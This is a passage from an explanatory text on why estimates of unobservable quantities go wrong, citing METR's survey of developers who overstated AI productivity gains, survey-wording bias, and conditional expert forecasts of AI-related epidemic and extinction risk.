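Mistakes are hardest to avoid on questions about quantities that nobody observes. A developer who uses AI on a task learns how long it took, but never how long it would have taken without AI, so even daily practice doesn't help. METR asked respondents two questions about value that should have had about the same answer: how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and what fraction of the value would have remained. The answers differed noticeably. METR could look at the public work of two of the seven respondents who reported the largest gains, and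 concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Survey wording can make such answers look better than they are. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, points out that people slowed down by AI cannot report the slowdown in response to an item such as "AI makes me more productive". They can only disagree, as would people for whom AI makes no difference.

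This last mechanism applies fully to estimates of the chance of extinction. Nobody has observed that quantity, and no experiment can randomly assign some worlds to develop HLMI and others not to. METR, by contrast, could correct the developers' impression by adding up observed times. For long-run risk, the nearest equivalent is to break the question into steps that researchers can measure, as the biology studies did. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk under different possible results of repeating the trial with newer models. The median estimate for 2028 was 0.3% if 5% of the beginners with AI succeeded and 1.3% if half of them did. A trial can show which result is correct, but nobody has checked the forecasters' judgment of how likely laboratory skill is to lead to an epidemic.
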